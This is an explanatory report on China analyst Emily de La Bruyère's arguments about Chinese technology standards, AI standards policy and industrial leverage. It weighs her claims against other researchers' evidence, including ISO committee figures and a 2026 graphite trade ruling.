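# Emily de La Bruyère on China's technology standards strategy and AI competition

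## Who is Emily de La Bruyère, and what does a reader need to know first?

Emily de La Bruyère is a China analyst who argues that the United States and China have different goals in their technology competition. American companies and agencies try to invent new technology first, while the Chinese government, in her account, acquires the results cheaply and concentrates on controlling the standards, supply chains and markets through which the technology reaches the world. "Beijing is winning because it isn't racing," she told a Senate committee in July 2025, in testimony that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) published as *Innovation in the Crosshairs* (2025). One of her examples is the solar cell. Bell Labs in New Jersey made the first practical one, and by her figure China now holds about 90 percent of the supply chain. She acknowledges that China also tries to invent first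 in a few fields, such as materials science, where she thinks an early lead could decide the competition.

### Career and method

De La Bruyère co-founded Horizon Advisory, a consultancy, and is a senior fellow at FDD, a research institute in Washington. China Forum's *2026 Agenda* (2026), the programme of an annual conference at the Victims of Communism Museum in Washington, still listed both posts in autumn 2026 and scheduled her for a November 10 panel on technology and authoritarian rule. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Emily de La Bruyère*, a witness biography from early 2025, also lists a visiting fellowship at Purdue University's Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy and a non-resident fellowship at the National Bureau of Asian Research. Her degrees are from Princeton and Sciences Po in Paris.

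Much of the argument attributed to de La Bruyère is joint work with Nathan Picarsic, Horizon's other co-founder and also a senior fellow at FDD. FDD's *Emily de La Bruyère* and *Nathan Picarsic* credit each of them with the first Western analysis to document China Standards 2035, a Chinese research project on standardization policy that began in 2018. Many people also use that name for the policy that followed. The sentence crediting her also appears in the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy's *Emily de La Bruyère*, but it seems to come from a shared biography, so it probably isn't independent confirmation.

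De La Bruyère reads what Chinese officials, scholars and companies write for each other in Chinese, then looks for matching movements of money and goods. Her testimony *China's Strategic Aims in Africa* (de La Bruyère, 2020) is an example. She starts with a slogan in official planning, "Two Markets, Two Resources", which she reads as an instruction to shield China's own market and resources while penetrating everyone else's. She traces the slogan through industrial programmes and five-year plans, then turns to researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution. One of them, Yao Guimei, argued in 2003 that buying minerals on the open market left China exposed to prices that others controlled, and listed African minerals to pursue, including cobalt. De La Bruyère compares that list with later deals, including a 2007 agreement, initially valued at $9 billion, that gave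 a consortium of Chinese firms mining rights in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

The fit is suggestive but looser than it looks, because a scholar at a state academy may be explaining policy, lobbying for it or just writing an article, and a deal four years later is not enough to tell which. Her readings of Chinese intent depend heavily on how much authority each text had, which has to be argued case by case.

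Her claims are better supported when they rest on company records. Horizon Advisory's *Buyer Beware*, a guide to Chinese ties in the American solar industry, examines SEG Solar, which presents itself as a purely American company and lists factories in the United States and Indonesia. The firm's analysts found an SEG Solar (Jiangsu) in Chinese corporate registries, with the same website and operating out of Nanjing. They also found from American shipping data that 98.1 percent of its shipments went to the United States. Anyone with database access can check these findings. Even with such records, the firm often says only that something "appears" to be so. Horizon also used government and corporate documents to study aluminium from Xinjiang, and found eight large producers with possible ties to state labour-transfer schemes, as Global Trade Review reported in *Warnings sounded over Xinjiang-made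 aluminium in global supply chains*.

Seven of the twelve footnotes in *Innovation in the Crosshairs* cite earlier work by de La Bruyère and Picarsic or by Horizon. They include every note to her three leading examples: solar power, 5G mobile networks and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The cases about single companies rely more on outside reporting, such as a Wall Street Journal investigation of the self-driving truck firm TuSimple. Self-citation is normal for specialists with few peers, but it leaves her broadest claims with the least independent support in the paper.

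### Horizon Advisory and FDD

Horizon Advisory describes itself as an independent consultancy and data platform that helps businesses, investors and governments respond to geopolitical and technological change. *Buyer Beware*, for example, offers developers and financiers of clean-energy projects a checklist for finding out who owns or influences their suppliers. They need to know because a 2025 American law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, denies certain tax credits to projects that receive material assistance from a "prohibited foreign entity", a category that includes many Chinese-owned and Chinese-influenced companies. The checklist covers ownership, minority stakes, borrowed technology, Chinese factories and the past employers of a company's executives.

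This bears on her policy advice, because in January 2026 she urged Congress to use the same foreign-entity rules as a model for other industries, including transport. Horizon helps clients trace Chinese ties, so it would plausibly get more work if Congress agreed. This is an inference from the firm's work, not evidence that a client shaped any recommendation. Horizon doesn't name any customers in its description of them, so readers can't tell from it which industries pay for the research.

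Picarsic has a further interest because he manages Futura, a fund that invests in early-stage industrial companies, according to a conference biography, Solar Energy Events' *Nathan Picarsic*. The two analysts' programme of rebuilding American industry could help such companies. The biography connects only him with the fund.

FDD, by contrast, publishes research and sends its fellows to testify. In FDD's *Transparency and Trust* (2026), one fellow described it to a Senate committee as a nonpartisan institute for national security and foreign policy. "Nonpartisan" here means independent of the political parties but not neutral about policy. De La Bruyère's own testimony for FDD, for example, is advocacy from the first paragraph.

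### How a technical standard is made

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products work together or meet a set level of performance. For example, builders of ships, cranes, lorries and railway wagons all design for a few standard sizes of shipping container, so a container can cross an ocean and a continent without anyone unpacking it.

Most such agreements are made in standards bodies, whose members draft and approve specifications. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has hundreds of committees on subjects from autonomous vehicles to sewing needles. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical equipment, and the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the specifications for mobile networks. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are governments.

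Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe how standards bodies work. When an industry needs a new standard, the body forms a technical committee or working group. Its members are engineers and researchers, many of them employed by companies, along with academics and sometimes public officials. They submit proposals, debate them, compromise and settle the text by vote or consensus. The work is dull and takes eighteen months to three years, sometimes longer. Whoever writes a strong early draft tends to have outsized influence on the final text, which favours participants with money and staff to spare.

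Most international standards are voluntary because standards bodies, unlike governments, cannot punish a manufacturer who builds something else. A specification succeeds or fails depending on whether companies find it useful. When ISO's container committee could not agree on one design, it approved several and left the market to choose. Sheehan and Feldgoise regard voluntary adoption as the main defence against abuse, because if a government forces a bad standard through a committee, the industry may ignore it.

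The defence has gaps. The European Union and China sometimes write standards into their regulations, which makes the standards binding. World Trade Organization rules also push governments to base product requirements on international standards instead of domestic ones. A country that gets its own specification approved by a weak international body can then impose it at home as the "international" standard, which puts foreign companies at a disadvantage.

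Companies make money from standards mainly through patents. Suppose one company held the patent on the corner fitting that cranes grip, and ISO wrote that fitting into the container standard. Every container maker who followed the standard would need a licence. Lawyers call such a patent "standard-essential", and its owner can collect royalties from the whole industry, although standards bodies generally ask owners to license on fair and reasonable terms. The company would also have its factory running before its rivals had read the specification. Once ports had bought cranes to match, only a much better fitting would be worth the change. A country whose companies own many such patents gains these advantages many times over, and its government may gain some leverage from other countries' reluctance to switch.

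All of that concerns formal standards, which a standards body has approved. A de facto standard prevails without that approval because a widely used product embodies it. This would have happened with shipping containers if one giant shipping line had used so many of its own size that ports bought cranes to fit them. Sheehan and Feldgoise find something like this in Chinese railway projects abroad, where financing packages often require Chinese specifications and the buyer may then depend on Chinese firms for maintenance. They also report that there are few documented cases.

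De La Bruyère uses the word "standards" for both formal standards and de facto ones set by the market, and at times for something broader. Her Africa testimony covers rail gauges, financial technology, and Chinese standards for the continent's trade and politics. This breadth matters when other analysts dispute her. Evidence that Chinese delegates rarely manage to bend ISO's rules counts against a claim about formal standards, but not against a claim that Chinese equipment will become the de facto standard by selling everywhere. Likewise, a large market share for Chinese equipment does not show that China controls the committees.

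### Three policies behind the argument

In 2015, the Chinese government issued Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan to become a leading manufacturer in chosen high-technology industries. Horizon Advisory's *Sunburn* (2024), a study of the solar industry, treats the plan as a bid to dominate manufacturing. Horizon argues that Chinese planners favour industries that many others depend on, such as semiconductors and energy, and industries undergoing technical change, where established foreign companies are easiest to displace.

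Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian industry and the armed forces. De La Bruyère interprets it more broadly. In her January 2026 testimony, FDD's *Embedded Threats*, she describes it as a way to turn commercial positions abroad into a forward military presence, and she includes transport systems in the policy's scope, from toll roads to the laser sensors that map traffic and crowds.

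Export controls require companies to get a government licence before selling listed goods or know-how abroad. The United States has used them since 2022 to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. They are the main tool of technology denial, the policy of keeping advanced technology from a rival. De La Bruyère would put more weight on market protection, which means keeping the rival's companies, components and software out of the home market. She would still use denial, but *Innovation in the Crosshairs* reserves it for strategic areas such as military research and government-funded work.

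### Testimony

Three of her appearances have been before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its twelve members, who are not legislators. The Commission holds hearings and sends Congress an annual report with recommendations, but it cannot draft or vote on bills.

*Emily de La Bruyere*, a 2020 witness biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, gives the subject of the earliest appearance below.

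- March 2020: Senate Banking Committee, on the threat from Chinese state-owned enterprises in American infrastructure.
- May 8, 2020: U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, on China's strategic aims in Africa.
- March 2023: the same Commission, on China's global influence and interference activities.
- July 26, 2023: House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, a joint written statement with Picarsic on American leadership in critical and emerging technologies.
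- February 2025: the Commission, for the third time.
- July 23, 2025: Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship, on Chinese industrial espionage.
- January 21, 2026: the oversight subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee, on foreign ownership and hidden hardware in American transport systems.

The most recent of these hearings gives some idea of how her warnings are received in Washington. According to the official record, the House Judiciary Committee's *Embedded Threats* (2026), the Republican chair, Jefferson Van Drew, and the senior Democrat, Jasmine Crockett, both called foreign threats to transport systems a serious issue before she had spoken. But Van Drew blamed foreign contractors, Chinese components and lax licensing of truck drivers, while Crockett blamed the Trump administration's cuts to the agencies that defend American networks.

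## What did she say China Standards 2035 was, and what became of it?

In April 2020 de La Bruyère and Picarsic wrote an article for TechCrunch, an American technology news site, about a plan they expected Beijing to publish that year under the name China Standards 2035. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), which manages national standards, had begun the planning phase in 2018, and that phase had just ended after two years. *Power is 'up for grabs'* (Kharpal 2020), a CNBC report from the same month, gave the same timetable and described a blueprint for the next fifteen years.

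The two analysts did not have the strategy itself, so they read a document Beijing had released in March, the "Main Points of National Standardization Work in 2020", as a preview. They found three priorities in it. The first was to write standards for emerging industries, where few rules existed yet. The second was to write them for virtual systems, the networks and software that carry information. The third was to internationalize those standards, so that foreigners worked to Chinese specifications. The analysts concluded that success would give Beijing coercive power over everyone who depended on those specifications.

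De La Bruyère explained the reasoning at greater length in "Setting the Standards", her chapter in *China's Digital Ambitions* (2022), which she edited with Doug Strub and Jonathon Marek. She traces the urgency to a theory of industrial revolutions found in Chinese journals. According to this theory, the countries that wrote the rules for a mature technology keep their lead because everyone else has built to fit those rules. A new technology needs new rules, which gives latecomers a chance to write them. Du Chuanzhong of Nankai University, one of her sources, argued in 2019 that the United States had won a lasting advantage this way in the computing boom of the 1970s. He thought the advantage was now passing to emerging economies, with China in front.

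In the volume's introduction, she compares a state that controls digital networks with Amazon, which she says dominates American retail by deciding what shoppers see rather than by making better goods. She argues that such a state could easily "threaten an adversary's ability to see, talk, or move". But writing a specification doesn't give a state the power to coerce others in this way, because cutting someone off requires control of the equipment, the network or the supply of parts. Her conclusion therefore holds only if Chinese companies build and run the systems as well as write the rules for them.

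### What Beijing says at home

Much of the case relies on what Chinese officials and scholars tell each other. *China as a 'cyber great power'*, a 2021 Brookings Institution paper by Rush Doshi, de La Bruyère, Picarsic and John Ferguson, compares this with what they tell foreigners. Since 2014 the phrase "cyber great power" has appeared in the title of almost every major speech on network strategy that Xi Jinping has given to a domestic audience, but Foreign Ministry spokespeople used it only once in six years. When discussing standards abroad, officials talk about cooperation that benefits everyone, while at home Xi describes a contest between great powers for "discourse power", meaning influence over the ideas and rules that others follow. Doshi and his co-authors infer that Beijing plays down its ambitions to avoid alarming foreigners. The U.S. State Department helped fund both this paper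 and the 2022 volume.

De La Bruyère repeatedly quotes the slogan that whoever obtains the standards gains the world. *China's quest to shape the world through standards setting*, her 2021 article for the Hinrich Foundation, opens with it and argues that Beijing would spread its standards through an Asia-Pacific trade agreement and the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure projects abroad. The slogan also appears in the Brookings paper and in her 2022 chapter, and each time the source is the same 2015 article in Zhejiang Daily, a provincial newspaper. One newspaper article is thin support for a claim about national strategy, but the sentiment is common. In *Strategic technology competition revisited*, a late 2025 study of China's AI standards policy, Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin cite China's main planning agency for a similar maxim, that first-tier firms set standards and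 third-tier firms sell products.

Naomi Wilson thinks outsiders should discount this kind of talk. In *China Standards 2035 and the Plan for World Domination* (2020), she compares Made in China 2025 to a coach's speech before a game and expects the standards plan to be similar, "part inspirational, part aspirational, and part chest-puffing propaganda". Wilson worked for the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association with an interest in open markets, and she also criticised American tariffs on Chinese goods in the article. Her objection is still reasonable. The Brookings paper is good evidence that Chinese leaders want to win a competition over standards, but it can't show that they are able to, and officials who write for their superiors have reasons to exaggerate. Both sides were also arguing in 2020 about a plan that Beijing had not yet released.

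### The Outline of October 2021

The national strategy came out in October 2021, later than de La Bruyère and Picarsic had expected, under the name National Standardization Development Outline. A SAC notice that she cites in her 2022 chapter helps to explain the delay. At a meeting in January 2020, three months before the TechCrunch article, SAC closed the China Standards 2035 project and opened a new research project on national standardization strategy. By 2022 she was describing China Standards 2035 more accurately, as a research programme that laid the foundation for a strategy. The earlier confusion was understandable, since SAC's own director was still discussing progress on the "plan" with British counterparts in August 2020.

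Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson (2021) write in *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy* that ministries and local standards bureaus fiercely resisted the project's recommendations because they stood to lose their power to set standards. Sheehan and Feldgoise say the government never fully adopted the recommendations.

Those recommendations favoured a larger role for industry, and the Outline kept that aim. Its target was for standards to come equally from the government and the market by 2025, according to the translation by CSET (2021), a research centre at Georgetown University. Sheehan and colleagues take this target seriously because no government employs enough engineers to write every standard a modern economy needs. But they expect it to strengthen the state-centred system, so it does not refute de La Bruyère's argument.

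Her summary of the Outline is more open to question. She describes a fourteen-year project to develop standards, especially for emerging and digital technology, and export them. The Outline includes both aims, but it also sets goals for farming, services, health and safety. Sheehan and colleagues were most struck by a domestic purpose, which was to set standards high enough to force China's own manufacturers to improve. They warn that this could instead lock factories into technology that soon goes out of date.

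The Outline's best-known target also concerns the standards China takes in. It called for the "conversion rate" of international standards to exceed 85 percent by 2025, which appears to mean the share that China adopts as its own. Sheehan and Feldgoise, who describe the target as 85 percent alignment between domestic and international standards, called it unrealistic. Yet *China Standardization* (2026), a presentation by SESEC, a project funded by European institutions to follow Chinese standards policy, cites a Chinese specialist's figures that put the adoption rate above 94 percent by early 2026. Both could be right, because a country can adopt nearly every international standard and still keep thousands of domestic ones with no equivalent abroad. Sheehan and colleagues had warned in 2021 that officials could easily manipulate the figure. On either definition, meeting the target mostly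 brings Chinese standards closer to other countries', except when China adopts a specification that it first pushed through a weak international body.

The 2020 forecast correctly predicted a top-level strategy that would stress new technology and influence abroad, but it got the date wrong. The forecast was made before the bureaucratic struggle that reshaped the policy.

### Seats and votes

De La Bruyère claims more broadly that China is gaining control of how the world sets standards. The posts China holds on standards committees are a rough check on that claim. A country can just take part in an ISO committee, or hold its secretariat, which runs the committee's work and helps set its agenda. The table combines figures from Sheehan and Feldgoise, SESEC, and the Dutch research institute Clingendael.

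| Date | ISO committees with Chinese participation | Secretariats held by China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 465 | not given | Sheehan and Feldgoise |
| 2021 | 668 (third place) | 69 (sixth place) | Sheehan and Feldgoise |
| March 2025 | 778 (first place) | 90 (third place) | Clingendael |
| Early 2026 | 99 percent | 104 (fourth place) | SESEC |

The last two rows probably use different counting rules. In Clingendael's data, 104 secretariats would have put China second, behind Germany's 134 and ahead of the United States' 92. The increase is still clear, and it supports de La Bruyère's 2022 argument that critics were looking at China's current share and ignoring its growth. But China held slightly fewer secretariats in 2021 than in 2016, so the number was roughly flat during the years when Washington became alarmed, and the larger rise came afterwards.

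China still participates in far more technical committees than it leads. In July 2025, ISO's secretary-general, Sergio Mujica, said that Chinese experts sat on about 99 percent of technical committees and that China led around 10 percent, China Daily reported. De La Bruyère conceded in her 2022 chapter that Chinese influence over the whole system was then limited, and that only about 2 percent of international standards were Chinese-led.

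She finds more influence in telecommunications. At the ITU's standards arm, China held 34 of 225 management posts, well ahead of South Korea in second place. At 3GPP, it held 15 of the 44 chair and vice-chair positions she counted, against nine for the United States. The ITU figures are weaker evidence of influence than they seem. Sheehan and Feldgoise report that Chinese companies collect subsidies for each proposal, that many ITU proposals are poor, and that many companies no longer take part in the ITU's standards work or follow its standards. The 3GPP figures are stronger evidence because mobile networks around the world use 3GPP's specifications.

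De La Bruyère also tried to measure how much China gains from holding a committee's secretariat. About half of the ISO committees with a Chinese secretariat published a standard that China had recommended in 2019 or 2020, compared with a quarter of all committees. Holding secretariats may well help China, but it would also be likely to seek them in fields where its companies already had proposals to make, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

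Her strongest argument is that Beijing can press Chinese companies to act together, whereas American companies on a committee pursue their own interests. One ISO delegate told her, "Other countries' delegates act like individuals. China's act like a group." Her main example is a 2016 meeting of 3GPP in Reno, Nevada, where almost all the Chinese companies backed Huawei's preferred method of encoding 5G signals. Du, who described the episode in print, attributed it to nationalism. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Chinese participants at two telecommunications meetings had orders to vote for Huawei's proposal, which plainly broke the rules.

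Sheehan and Feldgoise accept that such things happen but doubt that they are common. They examined comments that fifteen American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, sent to the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology when it asked about Chinese conduct. Only one described an actual case of undue influence, and two more said the concern existed. The American standards professionals they interviewed also called manipulation the exception. Sheehan and Feldgoise add that organisations may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China or an overreaction in Washington, and they call their conclusion tentative.

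Other researchers disagree along similar lines. LeidenAsiaCentre's *China's Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies* (2021) calls the risks "more often asserted than they are demonstrated". The Asia Society Policy Institute's *Stacking the Deck* finds that Beijing has become much better at winning approval for its own proposals and resisting those it dislikes. Clingendael notes that practitioners, including Europeans, have seen countries align their votes despite the rules against it. Together, this evidence establishes that Chinese bloc voting occurs, chiefly in telecommunications, but not that China has captured standards bodies in general. Nobody has run the systematic survey of participants that Sheehan and Feldgoise recommend.

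### Standards without a vote

Because adoption is voluntary, Wilson finds it far-fetched that Beijing could trick the world's engineers into choosing badly, again and again, as technology changes.

De La Bruyère's good reply is that a de facto standard needs neither a committee nor a trick. She says many contracts for Chinese-built infrastructure abroad, not just for railways, require Chinese specifications. Chinese companies have also entered multi-source agreements, private deals in which several manufacturers agree to make compatible products. She found 36 such agreements since 2000, with no Chinese participants before 2016, but in 2020 Chinese companies made up about a quarter of participants. No full database exists, so she compiled the list from press coverage and company announcements, and it may not be representative.

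The reply shows that voluntary adoption does not settle the matter, but it does not show how far Chinese de facto standards have spread. De La Bruyère cites cooperation agreements as one channel, using SAC's count of 98 agreements with 55 countries. Sheehan and Feldgoise call the agreements with Belt and Road countries largely ceremonial, and Chinese specialists told them that these agreements had "no substance". A country that buys Chinese equipment because it is cheap has also made a voluntary choice. Whether that choice gives Beijing any power depends on how much it would cost to switch suppliers later, which has to be worked out industry by industry.

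### AI standards in 2025 and 2026

AI was among the emerging technologies that most concerned de La Bruyère, and China has since written standards for it quickly. In July 2024 four government agencies set a goal of creating more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026 and taking part in more than 20 international ones, according to Shenzhen Daily's *China to set 50 new standards* (2024). By August 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology counted nearly 200 "key" AI standards in all, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Has Formulated Nearly 200 Key Standards for AI Sector*.

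A standard from October 2025 shows how these rules can work in practice. It grades organisations on how well they manage AI risks such as algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes. It draws on an international standard that Europe has also adopted, so a European company could reuse much of its existing paperwork. The standard is formally voluntary, but SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) warns foreign companies that Chinese customers may soon ask for an assessment, because voluntary standards in China tend to become conditions of market access. This weakens Wilson's defence inside China, though it gives Beijing no hold over markets elsewhere.

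The same update contains evidence against the picture of a well-coordinated state. At a workshop in April 2026, more than 80 experts reviewed ten draft standards for AI chips and computing. Seven were only guidance documents, because the technology was still changing too fast for firm rules. One draft, a common programming model for different makers' chips, drew overwhelmingly negative comments because many large chip producers could not meet its requirements. At a separate meeting that month, officials and companies including Huawei and Alibaba discussed reasons why Chinese AI firms abroad were struggling with international standards, including poor coordination.

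Rivalry between ministries has also continued. SAC has an AI standards committee, and the industry ministry has set up its own, which has issued 23 standards and has 261 more in preparation, according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization*. In March 2026 the authorities cancelled the scheme for assessing "standards innovation bases", the centres de La Bruyère cited in 2022 as an example of how Beijing helps companies refine proposals before taking them abroad. SESEC expects a leaner and possibly less ambitious system, with international influence still a long-term priority.

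China has meanwhile kept working through international bodies. In 2022 de La Bruyère found that Chinese experts led none of the 22 subcommittees in the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, and only three of its 17 working groups. SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* records that the committee met in Chengdu in November 2025, and that China promoted a new group there on neuromorphic computing (hardware modelled on the brain). The summer 2026 newsletter from ANSI (2026), the American national standards body, lists the launch in Shanghai of a World AI Cooperation Organization and seven new Chinese guidance documents on connecting AI agents to one another.

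Zhu and colleagues doubt that all this will soon make Chinese specifications the global norm. They argue that weaknesses in basic AI research limit Chinese firms' ability to set de facto standards beyond particular applications. Export controls restrict the firms' access to advanced chips, and barriers in the United States and parts of Europe keep their products out of important markets. Beijing has responded by promoting open-source AI and courting developing countries. Zhu and colleagues think Washington has made that courtship easier, because its coercive language towards allies has made the choice between American and Chinese standards less obvious to other governments.

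## How, in her account, does China turn industry into power over other countries?

In De La Bruyère's account, Chinese companies first acquire technology abroad, then produce it at scale with state support and capture a link in a supply chain that other countries can't do without. Beijing then uses that dependence to influence foreign companies and, through them, their governments. In her March 2023 testimony, *China's Global Influence and Interference Activities* (Foundation for Defense of Democracies, 2023), she calls the goal "asymmetric dependence", meaning that the world should need China more than China needs the world.

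The link China captures in a supply chain can be a low-profit one. One of her examples is packaging, the stage at which manufacturers enclose a finished chip and connect it for use, which every chip needs. She puts China's share at more than a quarter of all packaging and more than half of advanced packaging, which improves performance by stacking chips, but she cites no source for either figure.

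### Acquiring the technology

China acquires some foreign technology through espionage, but de La Bruyère told the Senate in July 2025 that much of the acquisition is legal. Her testimony, published by FDD, divides the legal part into two programmes. Under "Go Out", Chinese companies obtain technology abroad through investments, joint ventures, takeovers, recruitment and lawsuits that force rivals to disclose documents. Under "Bring In", Beijing uses China's large market and low costs to attract foreign research and production.

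TuSimple, the self-driving truck company, is her main example of "Go Out". It started in 2015 with Chinese capital and operated in both China and the United States. Its American presence helped it raise money and find partners, and gave it access to technology and data that later went to China. De La Bruyère adds that American investment reviews often miss minority stakes and limited partnerships, in which an investor supplies money without managing the company.

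Her example of "Bring In" is the drug company Eli Lilly. In the early 2000s, government incentives and low costs led Lilly to set up an outsourcing company in Shanghai's Zhangjiang High-Tech Park and move some of its research there. Other multinationals followed. Former employees of Lilly, Merck, AstraZeneca and Pfizer then founded state-funded Chinese competitors that could undercut their founders' former employers.

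Both cases show technology moving to China, but neither shows how much of this Beijing planned. In research centres everywhere, people leave large companies to start rivals, and Lilly's move made commercial sense at the time. State money probably helped the newcomers grow faster, but the Lilly case doesn't show how much it added beyond the ordinary effects of putting many skilled people in one place.

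### "State-led, enterprise-driven"

De La Bruyère calls the system behind these programmes the "State-led, Enterprise-driven" model. The state sets incentives and limits, and companies compete within them. In her February 2025 testimony, *Made in China 2025* (de La Bruyère, 2025), she argues that Americans notice the subsidies, tax breaks and cheap loans but miss the larger design. Under the 2015 plan, officials are also told to create conditions in which private investors fund the companies Beijing favours, suppliers cooperate with their customers, and foreign firms bring their research to China. Officials don't need to direct each decision, because a company seeking profit will tend to do what they want. She concludes that China "is not a market economy".

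Barry Naughton, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, told the same hearing that China is "a market economy at its base". In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Naughton (2025) also describes a state that steers companies, so he and de La Bruyère disagree less about the method than about what it achieves. He credits much of China's success in batteries, solar panels and electric vehicles to private entrepreneurs. Many small firms could enter those industries, and policy sheltered them for a while. They then competed brutally, and the survivors kept cutting costs as they grew. The government helped by training people and keeping its support steady, but it also wasted tens of billions of dollars on electric vehicles.

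Their explanations lead to different forecasts. If state direction creates dominance, Beijing should be able to dominate any industry it chooses. If Naughton is right, it will succeed mainly where many firms can enter, and the more direct controls of recent years will make success less likely. Chipmaking supports Naughton's explanation, because a modern chip factory is too complex for small entrants and China has repeatedly failed to create large national champions in that industry.

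De La Bruyère sounded more certain at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Made in China 2025* (2025), when a commissioner asked her panel which country was winning. "We can't make without China. China can make without us," she replied. Yet in her written testimony for the hearing, she said that Beijing exploits loopholes to keep access to foreign technologies it still depends on. Two other panellists said the United States was still ahead, though one was speaking only about semiconductors. The fourth thought China was winning in manufacturing.

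### A plan to 2049?

De La Bruyère presents Made in China 2025 as the first of three consecutive ten-year programmes that will make China the dominant industrial power by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. (Three decades from 2015 would end in 2045, so the last stage must run longer or start later.) The urgency comes from the theory of industrial revolutions that she also finds behind China's standards policy. Under that theory, a country that misses this opening may wait a long time for another.

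Naughton's history is less orderly. From 2006 to 2015, officials picked promising industries. From 2016 they tried to master a whole technological revolution in communications, data and AI, and from 2020 they put self-sufficiency first. Each policy continued after the next began. The turn to self-sufficiency was partly a response to American sanctions and technology embargoes after 2018, which no one could have built into a plan in 2015.

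He does support her on continuity. Chinese officials stopped talking about Made in China 2025 but continued the policy under the name "Manufacturing Superpower", and their technology roadmaps became more detailed while dropping published targets. The evidence therefore fits a lasting ambition better than a timetable. It also suggests that Beijing responds to American policy, so measures meant to reduce dependence on China may push China to reduce its own dependence faster.

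### How dependence becomes influence

The last step is the hardest to document. In 2023 de La Bruyère set aside open coercion, such as China's 2010 restriction of rare-earth exports to Japan, and focused on what she calls industrial influence. A foreign company comes to rely on China for customers, parts or technology, then lobbies its own government for policies that suit Beijing.

She has good evidence that Beijing tries to bring this about. In 2018 China's Ministry of Commerce publicly urged American companies to lobby against tariffs on Chinese goods. In 2021 reporters found that the Chinese embassy was pressing companies and business groups to oppose bills in Congress.

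Her company cases are weaker evidence of success. Ford planned a $3.5 billion battery plant in Michigan using technology licensed from CATL, a Chinese battery maker, which gave Ford a reason to argue that such plants should qualify for American tax credits. Volkswagen made about half of its sales in China in 2021, and its chief executive joined the German chancellor's delegation to Beijing in 2022. But a company that sells so much in China would want good relations with the country even if nobody there asked it to lobby. De La Bruyère concedes that clear causal links "can be difficult to tease out", because, she says, the campaign takes place out of public view.

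### The graphite case

De La Bruyère's fullest example is graphite, which batteries need for the anode, one of their two electrodes. By her figures, China's share of world graphite production rose from about 65 percent in 2015 to about 80 percent a decade later, as its output roughly quadrupled. She says this lets Beijing set international prices and gives it leverage over American battery companies and their customers.

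She saw that leverage in a trade dispute over battery graphite. In December 2024, five companies trying to produce the material in the United States asked for duties on Chinese imports. Battery makers with American factories, including Tesla, LG and Panasonic, opposed the duties. She argued that these manufacturers were in effect siding with China, against their own long-term interests, to keep their cheap supply.

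In American trade law, the Commerce Department decides whether foreign goods are subsidised or sold at unfairly low prices, and the U.S. International Trade Commission, a separate agency, decides whether they harm American industry. Commerce ruled for the graphite companies in February 2026. It calculated dumping margins of 93.5 to 102.7 percent, meaning that the price the law treats as fair was about twice what Chinese producers were charging. It also set a subsidy rate of 66.86 percent for companies without their own rate. But on March 12 the commission found that the imports did not harm American industry, so the new duties never took effect (U.S. International Trade Commission, *Active Anode Material from China Does Not Injure U.S. Industry, Says USITC*, 2026).

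The U.S. International Trade Commission had to decide whether Chinese imports had held back the creation of an American anode material industry. Its opinion, *Active Anode Material from China* (2026), accepts that Chinese material dominated the market, but the majority of commissioners blamed the industry's slow start on technical problems. No American producer had yet passed all of the battery makers' tests, which take years because stray metal particles can cause a short circuit and a fire.

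The majority also rejected the claim that Chinese prices determined what American producers could charge. Buyers had signed long-term contracts at prices that covered a producer's estimated costs plus a profit. Tesla agreed to buy 80 percent of the initial planned output of Syrah, which has a plant in Louisiana, at a price that gave Syrah a cash margin of about 12 percent. Panasonic's contract with Novonix, in Tennessee, allowed operating margins of 23 to 28 percent. The contract prices were higher than import prices, and the two producers had together raised nearly $2 billion.

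Jason Kearns, one of the three commissioners, dissented. He pointed out that more buyers listed price as a leading factor than anything else, and he thought American graphite could become a close substitute for Chinese graphite once it passed the tests. The producers had also submitted emails and meeting notes to show that buyers used Chinese prices to bargain with them, but the majority found only isolated references.

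The ruling confirms that American battery makers depend on China, but it weakens de La Bruyère's account of how that dependence works. The companies that opposed duties were also paying extra to develop American suppliers, and LG estimated that it had spent more than $33 million doing so. That evidence came largely from the buyers, who had an interest in the outcome. Their contracts don't oblige them to buy until a producer qualifies, when Chinese prices could matter more. The case concerned processed anode material in the United States, so it does not settle whether Beijing can set graphite prices worldwide.

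At the February 2025 hearing, a commissioner asked about a Chinese threat to restrict graphite exports. De La Bruyère answered that Beijing makes such threats to frighten companies into lobbying Washington but "doesn't actually follow through on them". If she is right, China's power comes from companies' fear of being cut off, and it would lose much of that power if manufacturers stopped believing the threats.

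### Sensors, shipping and telephone networks

In January 2026 de La Bruyère applied the argument to transport. Self-driving vehicles map their surroundings with LiDAR sensors, which measure distance using laser pulses. In her testimony for FDD, she put the Chinese share of the automotive LiDAR market at more than 93 percent, citing the market research company Yole Group. She also listed places that use Chinese sensors, including airports in Charlotte and Portland, road junctions in Chattanooga and drawbridges in Sarasota. The American government has identified some of the makers, including Hesai, as Chinese military companies.

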